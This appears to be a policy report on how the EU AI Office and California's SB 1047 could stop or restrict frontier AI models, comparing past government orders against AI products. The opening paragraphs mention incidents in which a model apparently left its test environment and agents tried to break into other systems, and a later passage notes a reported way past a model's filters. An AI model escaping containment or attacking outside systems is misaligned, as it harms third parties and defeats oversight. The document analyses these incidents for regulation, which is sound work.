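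The ban covered internal use even of a model that was not essential to any product, so it would have mattered more if the company had used the model for its everyday work. The European rules do not cover internal use as broadly.

The bill's 72-hour reporting duty might also have applied, because a model that leaves its test environment and attacks another company is acting on its own in a way no user requested. The developer could have objected that the event did not "demonstrably" increase the risk of critical harm. That objection would have been weak in the Hugging Face case and much stronger in the wiki case. In the RubyGems case, its strength would have depended on whether the researchers were right that the agents tried to break in.

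For any of these violations, a judge might have ordered OpenAI to stop similar tests until it had better containment. Such an order would have addressed the danger in July more directly than anything the Commission clearly has the power to do about an unreleased model.

Newer state laws adopt part of this approach. According to Huxiu, California's SB 53, which followed SB 1047, counts later training towards its computation threshold, and a 2026 Illinois law refers to development as well as deployment. Their main disclosure duties still begin at deployment, and they cover earlier stages mostly through outside audits and assessments of internal use.

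### Staff and speed

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the AI Office had 145 staff at the end of July, including 38 on its AI safety team and 34 on its regulation and compliance team. Stan counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models, which is probably the safety team at a slightly different date.

Even if everyone in both teams worked on general-purpose models, the total of 72 would be less than half of the 160 that Pour Demain recommended for this work by 2030. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, for a total of 110 at most, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. The same people have to read providers' Model Reports, follow up the copyright requests and prepare any cases against OpenAI and Anthropic. Since August, the office has also had many AI products to supervise.

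Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an AI risk non-profit, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. That seems right for safety. The Commission has instead spread its first requests quite widely, though a copyright questionnaire to 30 companies takes much less work than a single model evaluation.

The Commission's first cases under the Digital Services Act give some idea of how long proceedings might take, because the same institution brought them against similarly large companies under a law that was also new.

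| Case | Proceedings opened | First final decision | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | December 2023 | Fine of €120 million, December 2025 | Nearly 24 months |
| TikTok | February 2024 | Binding commitments on its advertising archive, December 2025 | Over 21 months |
| AliExpress | March 2024 | Binding commitments, June 2025 | 15 months |
| TikTok Lite | April 2024 | Binding commitments, August 2024 | Under 4 months |

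For X, TikTok and AliExpress, the first decision settled only part of the case. The Commission opened the X case quickly, less than four months after the largest platforms' duties began. Proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic in December 2026 or January 2027 would come four to five months after the Commission's powers over models began. If a case opened in January 2027 and took as long as the X case to reach a first decision, that decision would arrive around the end of 2028.

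The TikTok Lite case moved faster because the Commission announced plans to suspend a scheme that rewarded users for watching videos. TikTok suspended the scheme in the EU two days later and then promised to withdraw it permanently. The Commission had a specific feature to target and a clear power to order interim measures. In the AI cases, it would first have to decide which model or practice to stop, and its power to order interim measures against a model is open to challenge.

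### Political pressure

The US government has opposed European fines on American technology companies. Soares reports that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price". In December 2025, less than three weeks after the fine on X, the US State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, and four campaigners from entering the country.

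A case about Hugging Face might provoke less anger, because the victim is an American company and American lawmakers have proposed that developers be able to shut down dangerous models. The politics in Washington have also shifted. Uuk cites a Financial Times report that the EU has renewed its push for global AI rules since November, when voters' concerns about AI helped the Democrats win both chambers of Congress. The administration could still retaliate against a large fine, so the Commission may well prefer binding commitments.

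Researchers and civil-society groups, by contrast, sent the Commission a letter before its enforcement powers took effect, urging it to use them "with confidence and resolve". Touzet, whose organisation helped write the letter, expected the first three to six months to shape enforcement for years.

In November, the organisations Pour Demain, The Future Society and CeSIA sent an open letter to the leaders of the EU's member states. Two members of the European Parliament and the AI researcher Stuart Russell joined them. Uuk reports that they asked the Commission to follow its information requests with the rest of its powers, including evaluations, market removal and fines. They also want the EU to be able to check providers' claims about computation and test results, because the strictest duties now depend on what companies declare about themselves.

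The Commission could begin with an evaluation under Article 92, without settling the research exemption. It could check whether the models that OpenAI and Anthropic already sell show the behaviour that caused the incidents. If it found a serious risk, it could request safeguards for those models, whatever the courts later decide about the tests in May and July.

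## Which tools could stop a deployment

If the Commission tested a model and found a serious risk, it would still need a way to stop people from using the model. The Commission has not yet ordered any model off the market. But governments have stopped or restricted AI products several times since 2023, using data protection law, vehicle permits, export controls and informal requests. These cases give a fair idea of when such an order works.

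### Products that governments have stopped

| Product | Authority and power | Time to take effect | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy, March 2023 | Data protection authority, urgent limit on data use | About a day | OpenAI made changes; service back after 29 days |
| Cruise robotaxis, California, October 2023 | Department of Motor Vehicles, suspension of permits | Same day | Cruise never resumed driverless rides in the state |
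| TikTok Lite rewards, EU, April 2024 | Commission, threat of an interim measure | Two days | Binding promise to withdraw the scheme, after 105 days |
| DeepSeek chatbot, Italy, January 2025 | Data protection authority, limit on data use | Immediate on paper | No end date |
| Grok image editing, January 2026 | Commission inquiry and Californian demand letter | X acted before the letter | X's own partial restrictions |
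| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | US Commerce Department, export licence requirement | Hours | Department lifted it after 18 days |
| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | Request from the Trump administration | From first release | Public launch 13 days later |

In both Italian cases, the data protection authority, the Garante, relied on Article 58(2)(f) of the General Data Protection Regulation, which lets it limit or ban a company's use of personal data. The Garante's president signed the ChatGPT order alone on 30 March 2023 and the board ratified it nine days later, according to the authority's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). The order took effect when OpenAI received it, and OpenAI blocked users in Italy, as the European Audiovisual Observatory reported.

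OpenAI's managers met the board by video on 5 April. Six days later, the Garante offered to suspend the order if OpenAI met seven conditions by the end of the month. Among other things, OpenAI had to explain how it used people's data for training, let them object to that use, let them correct or delete false statements about them, and ask users their age. It did not have to retrain the model. ChatGPT was back on 28 April, according to DW.

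DeepSeek was less cooperative. On 28 January 2025 the Garante (2025) gave the two Chinese companies behind the chatbot 20 days to answer questions about their use of data. They replied within two days that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante (2025) called this "entirely unsatisfactory" and issued its order the same day. Romano's *Data Sovereignty and AI Regulation* describes the restriction as definitive, unlike the temporary one on ChatGPT. But the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the day before the order, and anyone could still download the model's weights and run them.

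Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, needed permits from California's Department of Motor Vehicles to run its driverless cars. On 2 October 2023, one of them hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were unsafe for the public to use and that the company had misrepresented safety information. State rules allow an immediate suspension if testing poses "an unreasonable risk to the public". SB 1047's release ban used almost the same words, but the Attorney General would have had to persuade a judge that the risk was unreasonable.

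California took a narrower step against Waymo on 11 November 2026, barring its driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure. Fortune reported that month in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that the cars kept running on city streets.

TikTok suspended the TikTok Lite reward scheme by the Commission's two-day deadline, so the Commission never had to issue the interim measure it had threatened.

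It is harder to tell whose pressure counted most in the Grok case, because Indonesia and Malaysia blocked the chatbot altogether while the Commission and California were acting. In early January 2026, users of the social network X were getting Grok to undress people in photographs. On 8 January the Commission ordered X to preserve its documents about Grok. On 14 January California's Attorney General opened an investigation, and X announced the same day that it would block such edits of real people. Two days later the Attorney General sent xAI a letter demanding that it stop, and on 26 January the Commission opened formal proceedings. Reuters reporters could still get some sexualised images from Grok in early February.

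### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, wherever they lived. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign staff. The models had the same underlying abilities, but Mythos 5 was for selected users, while Fable 5 was for general use and had more filters. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours. He describes the letter as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

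The department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The letter takes effect immediately, without public consultation. According to Just Security, the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

It was doubtful whether this power covered a hosted model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user receives an answer, not the weights or the source code, and that the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. The department could reply that foreign developers can copy a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers. The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, but the ban covered every foreign national. A company challenged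 the order in court on 23 June, and the department lifted the controls a week later.

The evidence was also disputed. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that a trusted partner had shown how to get past Fable's filters, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, and that in a demonstration it had reviewed, the technique found a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford, said almost nobody in the field thought the order had a factual basis, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

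On 26 June, the department relaxed the ban by letting Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Wording quoted by Tech Policy Press also exempted the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reported that the department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June after a review. Anthropic promised to give the government future frontier models for testing before release, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

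On 26 June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to about 20 customers approved by the administration. The company said it had done so at the government's request and did not want the arrangement to become the norm. After further government testing, it set the public launch for 9 July (Holmberg (2026), *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*).

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light". A White House official denied this, saying that companies needed no permission and that an executive order of 2 June barred mandatory licensing. The same order asks developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, according to *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026).

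### What the successful cases have in common

In the clearest successes, the authority could act, or credibly threaten to act, before a trial. The company also ran the product itself, so it could switch the product off quickly, and it wanted to stay on good terms with the authority. DeepSeek had little reason to care about Italy, and the Italian order achieved the least.

The authorities also generally had simple facts to prove. It is much easier to establish that a privacy notice was missing, a pedestrian was dragged or users were rewarded for watching videos than to establish the chance that a model will help someone attack a power station. The Fable order is the exception. It worked despite poor evidence because Anthropic complied first and argued afterwards.

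An authority that has to go to court can still act quickly. In August 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked the High Court to stop X from training Grok on Europeans' posts, and X agreed to suspend the practice within days. That is encouraging for SB 1047's court-based approach, though X gave up only some training data and didn't withdraw a product.

In several of these cases, the companies lost little by complying. OpenAI lost access to one country for a month, and TikTok lost one feature of a new app. A company would have far more reason to resist an order that removed its best model from the whole EU for as long as the danger lasted.

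### A hosted model due for release next week

Suppose an employee gives the authorities test records showing that a model can attack power stations. The company plans to release the model on its own servers in one week.

The Commission would not have time to give the normal ten working days' notice. It could use the exception for urgent cases, but it is unclear whether it can order anything before the model is on the market, and its rule on interim measures could be challenged. Its safest plan would be to warn the provider on Tuesday, hear the provider's response during the week, and have an order ready to issue when the model reaches the market.

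Withdrawing a hosted model right after release would be nearly as effective as blocking the release, since the provider could switch it off within hours. The Commission would need the employee's records, because the provider's Model Report might not arrive until release day. If the new model is only an update of one already on sale, the Commission could argue that it can act at once.

Under SB 1047, California's Attorney General could have asked for a temporary restraining order, and a judge could have ruled within days. The state would have had to show that the developer had probably violated the law and that serious harm would occur before a full hearing. The judge would have had only a day or two to review the documents. If the judge agreed, the order could have delayed the model's release until that hearing.

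California would have had a better tool than the EU AI Office for stopping the deployment if an employee came forward with documents. If the Attorney General had to fight over a subpoena first, the model would have been on sale before the state had a case.

### A hosted model with hundreds of millions of users

The Commission is in a stronger position once a model is in wide use. Nobody disputes that the Act applies at that point, the AI Office can test the model itself, and the Commission can issue a market order after about two weeks, or on the same day in an emergency.

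The difficulty is showing that a recall would be proportionate. Anthropic objected to the Fable order, arguing that a narrow technique for getting past filters should not lead to the recall of a model used by hundreds of millions of people. It said the same standard would halt nearly all new frontier models. An EU court would take that argument seriously, because every developer's filters have some weaknesses. The Commission would have to show that this model's failure was worse than other models' failures, for instance because an unskilled attacker could reliably use it to break into real control systems.

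The Commission would do well to begin with a restriction, such as requiring the provider to switch off the model's ability to act on outside computers. The provider could comply without losing most of its customers, so it would be less likely to resist. If the provider still refused, the Commission could only fine it.

To stop a deployment under SB 1047, the Attorney General would have needed a preliminary injunction, which would probably have taken one to three months. By then, millions of customers would have been relying on the model, and the company would have argued that months of ordinary use showed the risk was tolerable. The state could have responded with new test results or evidence of attempted attacks. A California judge would have acted more slowly than the Commission, but could have jailed executives who defied the order.

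### Open weights that people have already downloaded

Neither law could stop the use of a model whose weights thousands of people have copied. At most, either law could make the developer remove the official download.

SB 1047 would have given the state little power over people who only ran a copy of a model. The bill defined a developer as whoever did the initial training or a large enough fine-tune, so an ordinary user would have had none of the developer's duties. It also would not have let the Attorney General order a cloud company to cut off a customer who had broken no law.

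The two enforcers could still act against companies that build products on the weights. A business that offers the model to the public is much easier to find than a person running it at home. In the EU, national authorities can order an unsafe product off the market. Laws on hacking or weapons would also apply to anyone who used the model for a crime, but none of these measures would get the weights back.

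American export controls would probably do no better. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that they generally exempt software its owner has already distributed widely. Authorities have to act before open weights are released, so the lack of a waiting period between the Model Report and the release is a serious gap in the European rules.

### A model used only inside its developer

The AI Act gives the Commission no clear power to order a company to stop using its strongest model internally to write software and carry out AI research. The Commission would first have to show that neither the research exemption nor the preamble's exclusion of internal processes applies. It could ask about the model when examining the company's other products, and it might have a case if the model were essential to a public service.

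SB 1047's ban on unreasonable risk applied to internal use, with exceptions for work exclusively related to the training or evaluation of "the covered model", which most naturally means the model being used. If a company used that model to design its successor, the Attorney General could have argued that the ban applied because this was not training or evaluation of the first model.

Under SB 1047, California would still have had to learn about the danger. The Attorney General would have learned from the statement of compliance that the model existed, but a company might have delayed filing it by describing months of ordinary work as evaluation. Evidence that the work was not evaluation would most likely have come from an employee. With that evidence, a judge could have limited what the model could do or ordered the company to stop using it.

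| Case | Law | Tool and decision-maker | Proof needed | Likely time | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model due next week | AI Act | Urgent market order, Commission | Breach or serious risk, and urgency | Day of release | Power before release is disputed |
| | SB 1047 | Temporary restraining order, judge | Probable violation, and serious harm before a hearing | Days | State needs the evidence in advance |
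| Hosted model in wide use | AI Act | Market order, Commission | Breach or serious risk, and no milder remedy | Same day if urgent, otherwise two weeks or more | Provider can refuse and risk a fine |
| | SB 1047 | Preliminary injunction, judge | Probable violation; court presumes public harm | One to three months | Customers rely on the model |
| Open weights already downloaded | AI Act | Withdrawal of the official download, Commission | Breach or serious risk | Days to weeks | Existing copies remain |
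| | SB 1047 | Injunction against further distribution, judge | Probable violation | Days to weeks | Existing copies remain |
| Model used only internally | AI Act | No clear tool | That the Act applies at all | Unknown | Research and internal-use exclusions |
| | SB 1047 | Injunction against use, judge | Probable unreasonable risk | Weeks to months | Developer may call the use evaluation |

### Whether an EU order would stop a release elsewhere

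A market order can cover only the EU, because the Act defines making a model available as supplying it on the EU market. The company would decide whether to hold the model back elsewhere too.

The legal scholar Anu Bradford has a well-known argument that the EU's strict rules often spread beyond the EU, which she calls the "Brussels effect." If a company finds it expensive to make separate versions of a product, it may apply those rules everywhere. Restrictions can also spread by accident. In the Fable order, the Commerce Department restricted foreigners' access, and Americans lost access too because Anthropic could not separate the two groups.

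But developers can separate users by location fairly easily, if imperfectly. OpenAI blocked users in Italy in 2023 and kept ChatGPT running elsewhere. Google opened its Bard chatbot to the EU about four months after the United States and Britain, and Apple released its AI features on European iPhones about five months after American ones. If a fifth of a company's sales come from the EU, as in the earlier example, withdrawing the model only there would protect the other four-fifths.

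However, Cruise stopped running driverless cars throughout the United States two days after California suspended its permits. Waymo also paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide after California's order. Both companies would have struggled to argue that cars unfit for California were safe in Texas.

Whether a company would also act outside the EU probably depends most on the reason for the order. A company can treat a privacy rule as a local requirement, but evidence that its model can attack power stations would worry customers and governments everywhere. If the Commission published convincing test results, the company would be under heavy pressure to respond worldwide. If the company thought the Commission was wrong, as Anthropic thought the Commerce Department was, it would probably keep selling elsewhere.

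Fixes are more likely than withdrawals to spread to other countries. The Garante required several of OpenAI's new privacy tools only for people connecting from Italy, but in a statement quoted by DW, the regulator said the service returned with more rights for "European users". Once a company has built a better filter, it can easily use it elsewhere. An EU order that made a provider block attacks on industrial systems could therefore improve the model in the United States without removing it there.

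### How far a California court could have reached

In principle, a California court could have gone further and ordered a company to stop a deployment abroad. Courts can give such orders to companies they have authority over, as the US Supreme Court confirmed in *Steele v. Bulova Watch Co.* (1952), a case about an American who sold fake Bulova watches in Mexico. California courts would have had that authority over OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which all have their headquarters in the state.

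It is less clear whether SB 1047 itself would have applied to releases abroad. California courts presume that state laws do not govern conduct outside the state unless the legislature clearly intended them to. In *Sullivan v. Oracle Corp.* (2011), the California Supreme Court refused to apply the Unfair Competition Law to overtime that employees had worked in other states. Oracle had made its pay policy mainly in California, but the court held that the unlawful act was the failure to pay, not the policy.

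A developer would have used *Sullivan* to argue that making a model available to people in France happens in France, even if managers in San Francisco approved it. The state could have replied that the company makes a hosted model available from California, and that a user in France could attack California's power grid as easily as a user in Los Angeles. The second point is the best answer I can find, and it is strong for cyberattacks.

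SB 1047's definition of critical infrastructure fits this reasoning, because it covered systems whose failure would have a debilitating effect "in the state", wherever the attacker was. If a model threatened only European power stations, the Attorney General would have had to rely on another kind of critical harm, such as $500 million of damage by a model acting with little human oversight. That harm had no geographical limit.

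A judge could therefore plausibly have issued a worldwide injunction against a company based in California if its model could attack computers remotely. If the danger stayed abroad, the judge might well have limited the order to California or the United States. Even a narrow order against a foreign developer with no staff or assets in the state could have had the same result as Italy's order against DeepSeek.

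### Stopping development

If a company withdraws a model, the Commission has no clear power to stop it from training the next one. SB 1047 would have imposed duties on training itself, so a judge could have halted a training run if the developer had started it without adequate security, a safety protocol or the ability to shut the model down.

SB 1047's ban on unreasonable risk did not apply to training, so it would not have forced a developer to stop if it had met all the conditions for starting and then found halfway through that its model was becoming dangerous. The Attorney General would have had to show that the developer's own protocol called for a shutdown, or argue that the duty to take reasonable care before training still applied once training had begun.

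The Fable order affected development almost by accident, by cutting off Anthropic's foreign staff. Rozenshtein warns that controlling access to the weights this way could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. An order to stop training would need exceptions for safety work, and a judge could write those into an injunction more easily than the Commerce Department could fit them into an urgent letter.

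### Whether unused powers change what companies do

The Commission may never need to issue a market order if the possibility of one makes providers more careful. TikTok Lite is good evidence for this, because TikTok backed down within two days even though the Commission had never ordered interim measures under the Digital Services Act. Christoph also argues, without giving figures, that platforms took the law more seriously once the Commission began opening cases, although none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year.

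The release of GPT-5.6 also supports the argument. OpenAI accepted a limited release without a legal order, two weeks after the government forced OpenAI's main rival to switch off two models. OpenAI may have wanted the extra testing anyway, but it said openly that this was not how it preferred to release models.

Anthropic's conduct before 12 June is the best evidence on the other side. Bove cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Nobody had used export controls against a hosted model before, so Anthropic had little reason to expect them. TikTok, by contrast, faced a written power, a named feature and a deadline. A company can more easily discount a power it has never seen used than one an authority is visibly preparing to use.

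The cost of the precaution matters as well. Suppose a market order would keep a model out of the EU for six months. On the earlier estimate that the model earns $3.2 billion a year there, the company would lose $1.6 billion. If a precaution would remove any chance of an order, it pays for itself when it costs less than that chance multiplied by $1.6 billion:

- Better filters costing $15 million are worthwhile if the chance of an order is above about 1%.
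- A two-month delay in the EU, costing about $530 million, is worthwhile only if the chance is above about 33%.

An unused power can therefore encourage cheap safeguards even if companies think an order is unlikely. But a company would delay a profitable model on financial grounds alone only if it thought an order was quite likely. The Commission's public warnings in September probably made an order seem slightly more likely, but four months without a market order will have made it seem less likely again.

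Companies sometimes delay models for other reasons. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic postponed its latest frontier model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Amodei said the company could wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. The Commission was questioning Anthropic about its July incidents at the time, and this may have contributed to the delay. But Anthropic also had its reputation and planned share sale to consider, so the delay is weak evidence that EU law has a deterrent effect.

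A regulator can also weaken a power by using it badly. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that the administration was choosing who could use new models with "No law. No process. No oversight." Anthropic itself supports a legal power to block unsafe models, but wants the process to be transparent and based on technical facts. If the Commission based its first market order on evidence as weak as Anthropic described, and the EU courts annulled it, other providers would have good reason to resist the next one.
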